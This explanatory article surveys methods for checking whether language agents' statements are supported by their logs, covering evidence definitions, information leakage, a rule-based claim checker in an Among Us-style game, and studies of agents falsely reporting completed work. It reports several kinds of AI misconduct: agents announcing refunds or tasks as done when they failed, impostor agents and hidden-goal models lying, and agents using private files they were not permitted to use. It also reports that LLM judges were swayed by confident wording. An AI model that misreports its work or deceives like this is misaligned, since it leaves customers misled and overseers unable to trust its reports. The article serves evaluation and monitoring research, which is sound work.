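# Checking whether language agents' statements are supported by their own state

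## What does it mean for an agent's state to support what it says?

A language agent is a computer program in which a large language model's output determines what the program does next. The program sends the model a text called the context, which contains instructions, earlier messages and descriptions of the available tools, such as a search function or a payment system. The model then produces more text. Some outputs are messages to people or other agents. Others are structured commands, which the program runs as tool calls, adding each result to the next context. Many agents also write notes to a long-term memory and read them back days later. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposed a common framework for such agents, describes the model as part of a feedback loop with its environment.

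Agents constantly make assertions, which are statements they present as true, such as "the tests pass", "the customer has one booking" or "the supplier agreed to the price". Readers mostly want to know whether an assertion is true, but they often can't check quickly. Checking whether the agent had any basis for it is usually easier, because the agent leaves a record of what it saw and did, and researchers can also examine the activity inside the model.

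Suppose a seller's agent is haggling with a buyer's agent over a used camera. The buyer has a private file that lists her spending limit as 900. The seller's agent writes, "You can pay 900." The statement is true, but whether anything is wrong with it depends on how the seller's agent got the number. The buyer's agent may have mentioned it, or the seller's agent may have guessed it or opened the private file.

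### Recorded state and internal state

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) describes calls to a model as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the program puts it into the context again. So the context has to contain past turns, the results of actions, material from long-term memory, and often goals and plans. This helps anyone checking an agent, because most of the information available to the agent exists somewhere as text. An agent's recorded state is all such information that the system stores about a run: the context, the observations, the tool calls and their results, the memory, and any explicit record of beliefs.

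When several agents share a system, each agent's recorded state is only part of the full log. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a system that logs public speeches and votes, and also secret night actions and private observations. During play, each agent receives only the part visible to it, and the evaluator sees the true game state afterwards. A checker that judged a player's accusation against the whole log would credit the player with evidence it never had.

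An agent's internal state is the set of numerical activations inside the model while it reads and writes. People cannot read these directly, so researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict some property from the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate where an agent on a grid takes itself to be, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. The researchers also ask the model about the same properties in separate calls and analyse those answers separately.

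Two agents can have matching records and different internal states. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the reasoning text removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and reading them cannot show which denial is the lie, but a probe on the activations can usually distinguish the two. Terminology varies between papers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses "internal system state" for retrieved documents, tool outputs and reasoning traces, nearly all of which would count as recorded state under the definitions above.

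### Entailed, refuted or open

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give a definition of evidence that makes "having a basis" precise. Let S be the set of possible states of the environment. The agent's evidence σ is the subset of S that could have produced what the agent observed, and a claim φ is the subset of S in which the claim holds. Then there are three possible verdicts:

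- the evidence entails the claim if σ ⊆ φ, so that the claim holds in every situation still in play;
- it refutes the claim if σ ∩ φ = ∅, so that the claim holds in none of them;
- it leaves the claim open in every other case.

The idea comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows what is true in all the worlds it considers possible given its current information.

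In Zhao and colleagues' running example, a user tells an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which assumes that only one reservation matches the name. If the search tool lists every match and returns one, the evidence entails that claim. If it returns one reservation with a count of two, the evidence refutes it. If the tool returns only the first match it finds, the agent again sees a single reservation, but the claim is open because a second reservation would not have changed the result. The verdict therefore depends on how the tool works as well as on what it returned, and the agent knows how the tool works only from the tool's description.

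A verdict describes the evidence and does not predict what the model will do with it. In tasks like the one where the search counted a second reservation without showing it, 36 earlier agents took the irreversible action in 54% of runs, although most of them could report the count when asked separately. The newest Claude and GPT models in the same experiment never took that action.

An assertion is unsupported if the evidence refutes it, or if the evidence leaves it open without giving adequate grounds for it. These two faults differ in seriousness. If the seller's agent guessed when it said "you can pay 900", its evidence leaves that claim open. If the buyer's agent had shown a bank balance of 400 and a ban on borrowing, the same claim would contradict the record.

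Few people meet the standard of full entailment in conversation. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) gives its grader a looser rule for what an agent may conclude about a user. An assertion counts as supported if the source states it, or if roughly two or more independent signals point to it. Under that rule, several orders of vegetarian food would support "the user likes vegetarian food", even though they don't entail it. They would not support "the user is a vegetarian on principle", because the rule requires evidence of the principle itself, such as a stated conviction. Whether an assertion is supported depends on the rule used, so a rate of unsupported assertions means little unless the rule is stated too.

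The choice of rule matters even in the easy version of the camera case, where the buyer's agent wrote "our limit is 900". Strictly, the seller's agent observed only a message, and buyers can bluff, so the claim about the buyer's budget remains undecided. If the rule accepts a party's word about its own budget, the claim is supported, which is surely how most people would see it.

An agent's guess should not count as supported just because the agent has sent it through a tool. Suppose the seller's agent passes its guess to a summarising tool and gets back the line "buyer's limit: 900". The log now records this line as a tool result, but the tool would have returned it whatever the buyer's limit was, so the result doesn't rule out any possible limit. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that an operation can change a system's state without adding any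 warrant for the proposition that passes through it.

### Support and truth

The guessed 900 is true but unsupported. Philosophers have long held that a true guess is not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* traces this view to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates argues that true opinion is generally not enough for knowledge. The traditional analysis therefore requires justification as well as truth and belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* says that without good evidence or reasoning, a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess". For agents, the practical worry is that the same habit of guessing will produce a false figure next time.

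The opposite case, a supported falsehood, is harder to define. Suppose a stock-checking tool has a bug and returns 12 for an empty shelf, and the agent tells a customer that 12 units are in stock. The agent had a basis for saying this, but under the definition above, taken literally, evidence can never entail a falsehood. The actual situation, with its bug and empty shelf, could have produced the reading, so it belongs to σ, and the claim is false there. Epistemic logic has the same principle, Kφ → φ, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. Supported falsehoods are possible in practice because a practical checker assumes that tools work as documented and so leaves broken-tool situations out of σ.

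In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) design a gate that checks an agent's statements about itself and its user before release. Their model separates support from truth, so a supported statement may be false and an unsupported one may be true. A cryptographic signature on a source does not imply truth either, since it shows only who wrote the source.

An agent can also state things its model learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, without any support in its log. A rule that counted only the log as support would flag all such facts. He and Yu therefore keep general knowledge outside their rule unless the agent presents it as part of its own history, as in "I retrieved this document yesterday". That seems right for agents, though the boundary will not always be clear. For example, "buyers of used cameras usually go up to 900" is a kind of general knowledge,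 while "you can pay 900" is a claim about one buyer.

Confusing the two standards has measurable effects. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied automatic graders that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. A grader that checks whether the reference supports every claim will penalise a correct answer for adding a true detail that the reference lacks, while one that checks factual correctness will not. On 900 answers that people had labelled for correctness, changing the instructions from checking support to checking factual correctness brought grades closer to the human labels for most pairings of LLM judge (a language model acting as grader) and answering model.

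### Lies and hallucinations

An unsupported assertion need not be a lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie under this definition can even turn out to be true. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

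Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They estimate a model's belief by questioning it neutrally, then pressure the model to state something else, and count a lie when the statement differs from the belief. Inaccuracy, which means having a false belief, is a separate fault. The seller's agent did not lie if it guessed 900 and believed the guess. If it believed the limit was 700 and wrote 900 to push the buyer upwards, it lied, even though the sentence was true. The assertion is unsupported in both cases. Whether an agent's statements should be judged against its beliefs or its evidence is a separate dispute.

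Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, without requiring an intention to deceive. They assume the model believes whatever its context clearly shows, such as the content of a tool result. This assumption is workable for labelling data, but a model may overlook a line in a long log and make a statement that the log contradicts without lying.

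*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the prompt or the supplied context. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it describes a regulator rejecting a vaccine when the source article reports approval. A factuality hallucination is false regardless of what the agent's log contains. An unsupported assertion is closer to a faithfulness hallucination, but it is also judged against what the agent did and stored, so "I ran the tests" is unsupported if the log contains no test run.

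### Information the agent was not permitted to use

If support is the only standard, the seller's agent does best when it opens the buyer's file, because its evidence then entails the claim without relying on anyone's word. But something has plainly gone wrong, and describing it requires a second standard.

Permitted information is the set of facts that an agent is allowed to have and use in its role at a given time. Epistemic leakage occurs when an agent's statement depends on information outside that set. Disclosure occurs when an agent passes protected information to someone who is not allowed to have it.

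"Epistemic leakage" has no settled definition for language agents, and other papers use plain "leakage" for several different things. In *AgentLeak* (2026), it means that a sensitive field went out through some channel, which is disclosure in the terms above. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of negotiating agents, also counts partial leakage, where an agent only hints at its private information. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) considers a compromised assistant whose choice of message depends on a private diagnosis that it never states, while the overall pattern of its messages looks normal. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) concerns forecasting models that use information from after the date they are supposed to be predicting from. This last usage fits the definition here fairly well, with the date as the limit on permitted information.

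The closest measured case comes from role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gives a model a scene in which two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror they have hidden in the warehouse. The model's character can hear them but doesn't understand the language. The model does understand it, and when a companion asks what the men said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse. To test whether the model is using the hidden fact or guessing, Zhang pairs every scene with another that differs only in that fact.

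The definition uses "dependence" in this counterfactual sense. Suppose we change the buyer's file from 900 to 700, leave everything else alone, and run the negotiation again. If the seller's agent now writes "You can pay 700", its statement depends on the file. If it still writes 900, the figure came from somewhere else, even if the log shows that the agent opened the file. This test gives the following results for the three versions of the camera case.

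| Where the 900 came from | Support | Epistemic leakage | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's agent mentioned it | Supported, if the rule accepts a party's word about its own budget | No, if the seller's agent may use what the other side tells it | By the buyer's agent, if the buyer wanted the figure kept private |
| The seller's agent guessed | Open, so unsupported | No | No |
| The seller's agent read the file | Entailed | Yes | Not by this message, since the buyer knows her own limit; yes, if the agent also tells the seller |

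Leakage and disclosure can thus occur separately, and different agents are at fault in the first and third rows, although the message is word for word the same in all three rows. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) notes that any judge that sees only an agent's output can recognise protected content but cannot tell where it came from.

A checker with access to the log can compute the verdict twice, once from everything the agent observed and once from its permitted observations alone. If the full evidence entails a claim that the permitted observations leave open, that is reason to suspect leakage, but it does not establish it, because the agent might have opened a file, ignored it and guessed the same number. There are also formal proofs about what the available evidence can settle even in principle.

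### How detectors are scored

Detectors make two kinds of error. If the target is leakage, a false positive is an innocent statement that the detector flags, and a false negative is a leak that it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent statements flagged, FP/(FP + TN), and the false-negative rate is the share of leaks missed, FN/(FN + TP), where TN and TP count the statements correctly passed and correctly flagged. Most detectors give a score, and moving the threshold for an alarm trades one kind of error against the other. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for pure chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three leaks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two innocent statements score 0.5 and 0.1. The leak scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is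 5/6, or about 0.83. For the two models that deny the same hidden goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.5%, and at one threshold their probe catches 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. If lies are rare, most alarms can still be false. Among 1,000 denials with ten lies, those rates would give about nine correct alarms and thirty false ones. Whether a flag counts as an error also depends on the target. Flagging the guessed "You can pay 900" is correct if the target is unsupported assertions, but a false positive if the target is false ones.

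## How are statements checked against a log of what the agent saw and did?

The most direct way to check an agent's statements is to compare them with a log of its run. Games suit this method because the program running a game can record everything that happens in it. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game for this purpose, modelled on *Among Us* and similar games in which some players secretly work against the rest.

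Six agents move around a ship with ten rooms. Each runs on a vision-language model, a language model that can also take in images. Five are crew members, who have tasks to finish in particular rooms. The sixth is an impostor, who can kill a crew member in the same room and pretend to do tasks. At each time step, called a tick, an agent sees who is in its room and who is entering or leaving, but nobody elsewhere. When a player reports a body or rings the emergency bell, the survivors meet, speak in turn and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the impostor or finishing all the tasks, and the impostor wins once only one crew member is left.

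Players at these meetings make many claims about who was where and when. The game saves its full state at every tick, so a checker can later compare these claims with the saved state. Most earlier studies of such games relied on win rates and similar outcomes, which don't show whether the players' claims were accurate.

### From a speech to a verdict

The check has four steps. First, a program rebuilds each player's path from the log, including rooms the player only passed through. Second, a language model (here GPT-5.5) turns each speech into a list of structured claims. Each claim has a type, a subject, a room or a target, and usually a phrase giving the time, such as "at the start" or "when I found the body". Third, the checker converts that phrase into a range of ticks. Fourth, it uses fixed rules to compare the claim with the log over that range. This last step doesn't use a language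 model, so the same claim always gets the same verdict. The checker also stores the evidence for each verdict so that people can inspect it.

There are five types of claim:

- A location claim places a player in a room, or on a route through several rooms. The rule looks for that player in those rooms, in the stated order.
- In a sighting claim, the speaker reports seeing another player in a room. The rule tests whether the two could see each other there.
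- An activity claim describes a player as doing a task, travelling or waiting. The rule compares it with the logged tasks and movements.
- An accusation names a suspected impostor.
- A defence vouches for a player and gives a reason.

A claim can receive one of five verdicts: "true", "false", "wrong room", "near miss" or "unverifiable". "Wrong room" means the claim names the right activity but the wrong place. "Near miss" means a claim about duration, such as "I was there the whole time", was true only briefly. "Unverifiable" means nothing in the log can confirm or refute the claim.

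In one game, a crew member told the meeting, "I saw Diana alive in Security at ticks 2–3." The extractor records this as a sighting, with the speaker as subject, Diana as target, Security as the room and "ticks 2–3" as the time. This time is already in ticks, but if the speaker had said "this round", the checker would have to find the tick at which the round began. The checker then looks up both players at ticks 2 and 3. Diana was already dead, so the claim is false. It was probably a mistake, since a crew member had little to gain by lying about this. The speaker then cited the false sighting as confirmation of another player's story.

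These rules mix the standards of truth and support. The sighting rule checks a statement against what the speaker could see, but the location rule, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, checks only whether the named player was in the room. A crew member who guesses that Bob was in Storage therefore passes if Bob was there, just as the seller's agent would pass a truth check with its lucky guess of 900. The two standards rarely conflict when players describe their own movements, because the game shows every agent its own position.

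### Where an accusation comes from

Accusations are often true but unsupported, or supported but false. A crew member who picks one of the five other players at random has a one-in-five chance of naming the impostor. Another may see Bob hurry out of a room where a body is later found and reasonably accuse him, though Bob was only passing through. Scoring accusations by correctness alone would reward the first player whenever the guess was right and penalise the second.

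Yuan and colleagues record whether each accusation named the impostor and, separately, what it was based on. They classify an accusation as directly observed if the accuser could have seen evidence against the target, testimony-derived if it was based on what other players said, and strictly unsupported if it had neither basis.

An earlier version of their paper had only two categories, and counted an accusation as unsupported whenever the accuser could not have observed evidence for it. In one example, a crew member reports having seen nobody before the body turned up, then concludes from the others' accounts that "this is probably between Bob and Alice". Calling this unsupported seems harsh, because any player would listen to witnesses and compare their times. With three categories, it counts as an accusation from testimony.

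The accusation may still be wrong, because the group giving testimony includes a liar and honest players also make mistakes. As with the buyer's agent that announced its own limit, whether the accusation counts as supported depends on the rule, in this case on whether the rule counts other players' word as support. If testimony is kept as a separate category, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

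Because direct observation is defined by what the accuser could see, the log can show only that the accuser had an opportunity to see something incriminating, not that the accuser noticed it or based the accusation on it.

### What the check found

The main experiment used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In three settings, the same model played all six players. In the other six settings, one model played the crew against a different model as impostor. Each of the nine settings ran for 30 games from the same set of random starting conditions, for a total of 270 games.

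Across all three models, 15.1% of the crew's checkable location and sighting claims were false or named the wrong room. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the strongest agent, but the tables show it is the average for all three. As crew, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate at 11.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 16.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 17.3%. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude and Gemini do not overlap. GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate as crew, 81.1%, even though about one in six of its checkable claims was wrong.

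Of the accusations, 45.0% were based on the accuser's own observation, 43.4% on testimony and 11.5% on neither. The two-category version of the paper counted accusations based on testimony as unsupported, and reported that 53.5% of accusations were unsupported. This accounts for nearly all of the gap between 53.5% and 11.5%, and a little comes from averaging over games instead of pooling all the accusations. Both figures are accurate under their own rules, but a reader who saw only the 53.5% figure would conclude that the agents made up most of their accusations.

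Impostors made more false claims (22.1% of their checkable claims). The crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which the impostor had told a checkable lie. A crew can eject the right player for other reasons, so this figure doesn't measure how often crews noticed the lies. Of all ejections, with or without a lie beforehand, 69.1% removed the impostor. The rate after a lie varied between crews, from about 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 87% for GPT-5.5.

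### How much depends on the extractor

Because the rules are fixed, most of the uncertainty comes from extracting claims from the speeches. Yuan and colleagues had a person check 200 randomly chosen claims against both the speech and the log, and the extraction and verdict were both correct for 199. To test for omissions, a person listed every claim in 20 randomly chosen speeches. The extractor had found 220 of the 223 claims.

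Those results are very good, but another test was less reassuring. GPT-5.5 was both the extractor and one of the players, so the researchers used a Claude model to extract the claims again from the 30 games in which GPT-5.5 played every role, keeping the games, speeches and rules the same. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 played with text descriptions of each scene instead of images.

| GPT-5.5 in every role, 30 games | Original extractor | Claude as extractor | Play without images |
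|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's location and sighting claims that were false | 12.4% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| Accusations from observation | 45.9% | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| Accusations from testimony | 43.2% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| Accusations with neither basis | 10.9% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

Changing the extractor raised the measured rate of false location and sighting claims by nine percentage points. That exceeds both the effect of removing the agents' images and the gap between the best and worst crews in the main experiment. The measured rate of false claims by impostors also rose, from 20.5% to 30.0%. The sources of accusations barely changed, probably because an accusation names one player, so there are few ways to extract it.

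This does not necessarily conflict with the 199 correct claims out of 200. The second extractor may have made more mistakes, such as attaching the wrong time to a claim. Two accurate extractors can also divide the same speech into different claims. Suppose a player describes a route through five rooms and gets one of them wrong. An extractor that records the route as a single claim, as the instructions in this experiment require, produces one false claim out of one, while recording five separate locations would produce one false claim out of five. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the same point about fact-checking in general, that the score changes with the number of claims a text is split into.

 

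An extractor can also change what a claim says. If an answer gets a person's date of birth wrong and the extractor writes down the correct date, the checker will approve a claim the answer never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this with a prompt instructing the model to copy each claim exactly, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory". The method takes at most ten claims from an answer. The speeches in the game averaged about eleven claims each, so this limit would have left some claims unchecked.

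Copying is not enough when a sentence is ambiguous. In "I saw her leave", "her" could refer to either of two players, and an extractor that picks the wrong one may turn a true statement into a false claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces an extractor called Claimify, which identifies sentences that have several plausible readings when the context doesn't settle which is meant. In the paper's tests, the source text entailed 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted. The paper also grades extractors on coverage and on whether each claim keeps the context needed to judge it. In the game, a claimed sighting of Diana would fail that last requirement if it left out the tick, since she was alive at the start.

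Extraction is much harder when speakers are less explicit. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) used a language model to list the main claims in batches of tweets about an election and a football tournament. In one sample, their method matched 56% of the claims that people had listed. Their task differed from the one in the game because they wanted opinions such as "Trump is great" and gave the model thirty tweets at a time. Even so, the game's small vocabulary of ten rooms, six players and a few activities probably contributed a lot to the near-perfect recovery there.

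### Hints and presuppositions

QUACK prompts the model to leave out vague and unverifiable claims during extraction. Extracted claims that still turn out to be unverifiable do not count towards the rates. This is sensible for measuring errors in definite statements, but a player can mislead others without making a definite statement.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us* with agents based on Llama 3.2, an older model. They used another language model to classify the deceptive statements. Vague or noncommittal language made up 91.2% of them, and outright falsehoods 2.2%. Their example of a vague statement is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A rule can check whether a player was in Storage, but it can hardly check "near" or "didn't really see." People also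 find such statements hard to classify. On a sample of 50, two human coders agreed 73% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues describe the impostors as crude liars, because only 1.3% of the impostors' deceptive claims were near misses and the rest were flatly false. However, they instructed their extractor to discard vague statements, and their definition of a near miss covers only claims about duration. An impostor who mostly hinted would have contributed few claims to the count. The result shows that when these impostors made definite false claims, the log usually contradicted them outright, but it gives little evidence of how subtle they were in the rest of their speech.

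Presuppositions, which a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting, cause a related problem. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) gives the example "As you know, we've completed the wall", where "know" takes the wall's completion for granted. Words such as "again" also carry presuppositions. If a player says "Bob went into Medbay again", an extractor may record that Bob was in Medbay but drop the suggestion that he had been there before. A careful extractor could record the earlier visit as a second claim, which could then be checked against the log.

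Hints are harder to check, because the misleading part may be implied rather than stated. One impostor in the game asked, "why would I then openly admit I went through Security?" A checker can look up whether the impostor went through Security, as the question presupposes. But the impostor asked it to suggest that a guilty player would have kept quiet, and no log entry can confirm or refute that.

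Splitting speech into small claims can remove what makes it misleading. Suppose the impostor kills Diana in Medbay, walks out and later says, "I left Medbay and Diana died." Both halves are true, so both pass the check, but most listeners would think that Diana died after the impostor left. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses this effect of the word "and" along with several others. For example, if tariffs on France will rise, it follows logically that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will rise, but readers of the second statement will wrongly infer that the other countries may be affected.

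As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the inferences that people would probably draw from a statement, then checking those inferences as well. The statement's score is the share of inferences that pass. For the sentence about Medbay, the list would include "Diana died after I left", which is false according to the log. They acknowledge that the model may invent inferences that no reader would draw, which would lower the speaker's score for something it neither said nor implied.

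A language model can also judge the whole exchange without fixed rules. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge in a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* to look for 23 kinds of deception, including hedged speech, votes that don't match what the player said, and pretending to do tasks. The judge's labels had a rank correlation of 0.709 with a person's, compared with 0.803 between two people. The judge covers much of what rules miss, but its verdicts are harder to audit because they don't follow from a stated rule and a log entry. It seems reasonable to use rules for definite claims and a judge for the rest, as long as the two sets of results are kept separate.

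### When the log is incomplete

Some of the rules rely on what is missing from the log. The checker rejected one impostor's claim to have done a task in a room because the log showed that player's tasks only in other rooms. This reasoning uses the closed-world assumption, which holds that whatever is not on record did not happen. The assumption is safe in a game whose program logs every event, but *AgentMark* (2026) notes that other systems' logs can lack steps because of incomplete logging, failures during the run or deletion by the platform.

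Even if only a few events are missing from the log, many true claims can fail the check. Suppose each event is independently missing with probability ρ, and a claim passes only if the log contains all k events it mentions. A true claim then fails with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. If 5% of events are missing, a true claim about one event fails 5% of the time, and a true account of five events fails about 23% of the time, so agents that describe their work in more detail would look less honest. Some methods correct measured rates for checker errors, but they require an estimate of how often those errors occur.

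A log that stops early is easier to check against than one with scattered gaps, provided the checker knows where it stops. The checker can then label any claim about later events "unverifiable". When the gaps are scattered, the checker often can't tell a missing entry from an event that never happened.

Missing entries can also make the rest of the record wrong. After each meeting in QUACK, the game moves the survivors to random rooms, and the log records the move. Without those entries, the checker would start the next round with players in the wrong rooms and reject true statements about where they were.

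Logs of working agents also differ in what they contain. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging that ties events to the same run from logging that records isolated calls to models and tools. If an agent reports, "I emailed the supplier after checking the stock," isolated records might show an email and a stock query without showing that the same agent did both, or in what order. A checker that looks for false reports of finished tasks could then neither confirm nor reject the claim.

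## How often do agents report work that the record contradicts?

Agents' claims about their own work are easier to check than most, because the log usually contains the tool calls and their results. If an agent tells a customer it has processed a refund, a checker can look for the refund call in the log or for the refund itself in the company's database. The two checks can disagree, because the log shows what the agent did and what its tools returned, while the database shows whether the refund went through.

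A false success occurs when an agent reports a task as done but the environment's state shows it was not. For example, an airline's agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Crashes and refusals are visible, but a false success leaves the customer thinking the matter is closed.

### False success in customer service

Advani (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026) measured how often agents report work that the record contradicts in tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each conversation, a program passes the run if the final state of the environment matches the state the task required, and fails it otherwise. The study covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents passed 8,146 runs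 and failed 1,730.

Advani classified the failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contained admissions, handovers and open questions, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

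False successes therefore made up 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

A customer would probably rather know what share of success claims are false. The study doesn't report this, because its phrase search covered only the failed runs. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. If fewer of them did, the share was higher.

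The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models: it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in its false successes it tended to write reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The labels combine the wording of the closing message with the outcome of the whole task, so they don't test whether the particular claim was false. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel one order and change the address on another. The agent does only the first and closes with "Your order has been cancelled." The run fails and the message matches the completion phrases, so the run counts as a false success, even though the log supports the message. Such cases may be uncommon, since a human reader who saw 100 of the false successes in full confirmed 92 of them. But the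 reader was asked to classify how the agent had closed the conversation, not to check each claim against the log.

An agent can also report a false success that its record supports. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site. The researchers had set the network to return a forged success message, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Its claim was supported under a rule that trusts tool responses, but not under one that requires the agent to look at the order again before reporting.

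### Why were there so few cases in telecom?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the state of the environment. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has access too and can check whether the problem is fixed. Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes. One explanation is that an agent can't easily end the conversation by claiming that service is restored when the customer can see that it isn't and will object, so the agent has to keep trying or openly give up.

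Advani presents this as a hypothesis, which seems right, because the one domain that gave the customer this access also differs from the others in other ways. Its tasks involve troubleshooting devices, and agents may hand such problems to human staff more readily than they hand over refunds. Many of the completion phrases are about refunds, reservations and orders, so they may miss false claims about a phone connection. Missed claims can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the rate would rise only to about 21%, less than half the rate in the other two domains. Finding the cause would require running the same tasks with and without the customer's access.

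### Agents that record their own verdict

Phrase matching is unnecessary when agents report success in a fixed format. In AppWorld, a test with tasks such as making payments and managing email, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani used published runs of two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and excluded two that always wrote "success" when they finished. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. Overall, the two designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and 71% of those runs had failed.

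The result shows that false success is not just a product of the phrase lists, but it is weak evidence about current agents because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

Recent models did better in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot and then say whether they succeeded. Each agent made 75 attempts. Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, while two versions of an Opus agent did so in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41. About 5% of Astra's success claims were false, compared with about 27% of each Opus agent's.

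### Why did LLM judges do badly?

Companies often monitor agents by having another language model read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of tau2-bench runs with roughly equal numbers of false and true successes. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, under any of five prompts, even one that included the task's full specification with the expected actions.

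The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. Failed runs in which the agent used words such as "successfully" received failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than failed runs in which the agent said it had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 when the prompt left out the agent's closing message and 0.58 when the prompt included it.

Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. In AppWorld, where the input was the sequence of the agent's calls, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.95 for a classifier and 0.54 for the best judge.

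The AppWorld comparison is much weaker evidence than it looks. Every run in that test had failed, and the two groups differed only in whether the agent had written "success" or "fail". The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, so the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would have had no reason to score one group above the other, giving an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which status the agent had written, which a monitor can look up.

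Another comparison in the study has a similar problem. If a monitor flags the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, the classifier reportedly catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. These figures can be checked, because the number of correct flags can be written in two ways:

share of false successes caught × share of runs that are false successes = share of flags that are correct × share of runs flagged.

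Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so false successes made up 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, of the runs it scored. For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, which gives 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of runs can catch only about 22% of false successes. Much of the gap between 72% and 13% therefore comes from the different mix of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on that mix, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.64 is better evidence that these judges did worse.

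### Do the classifiers detect missing support?

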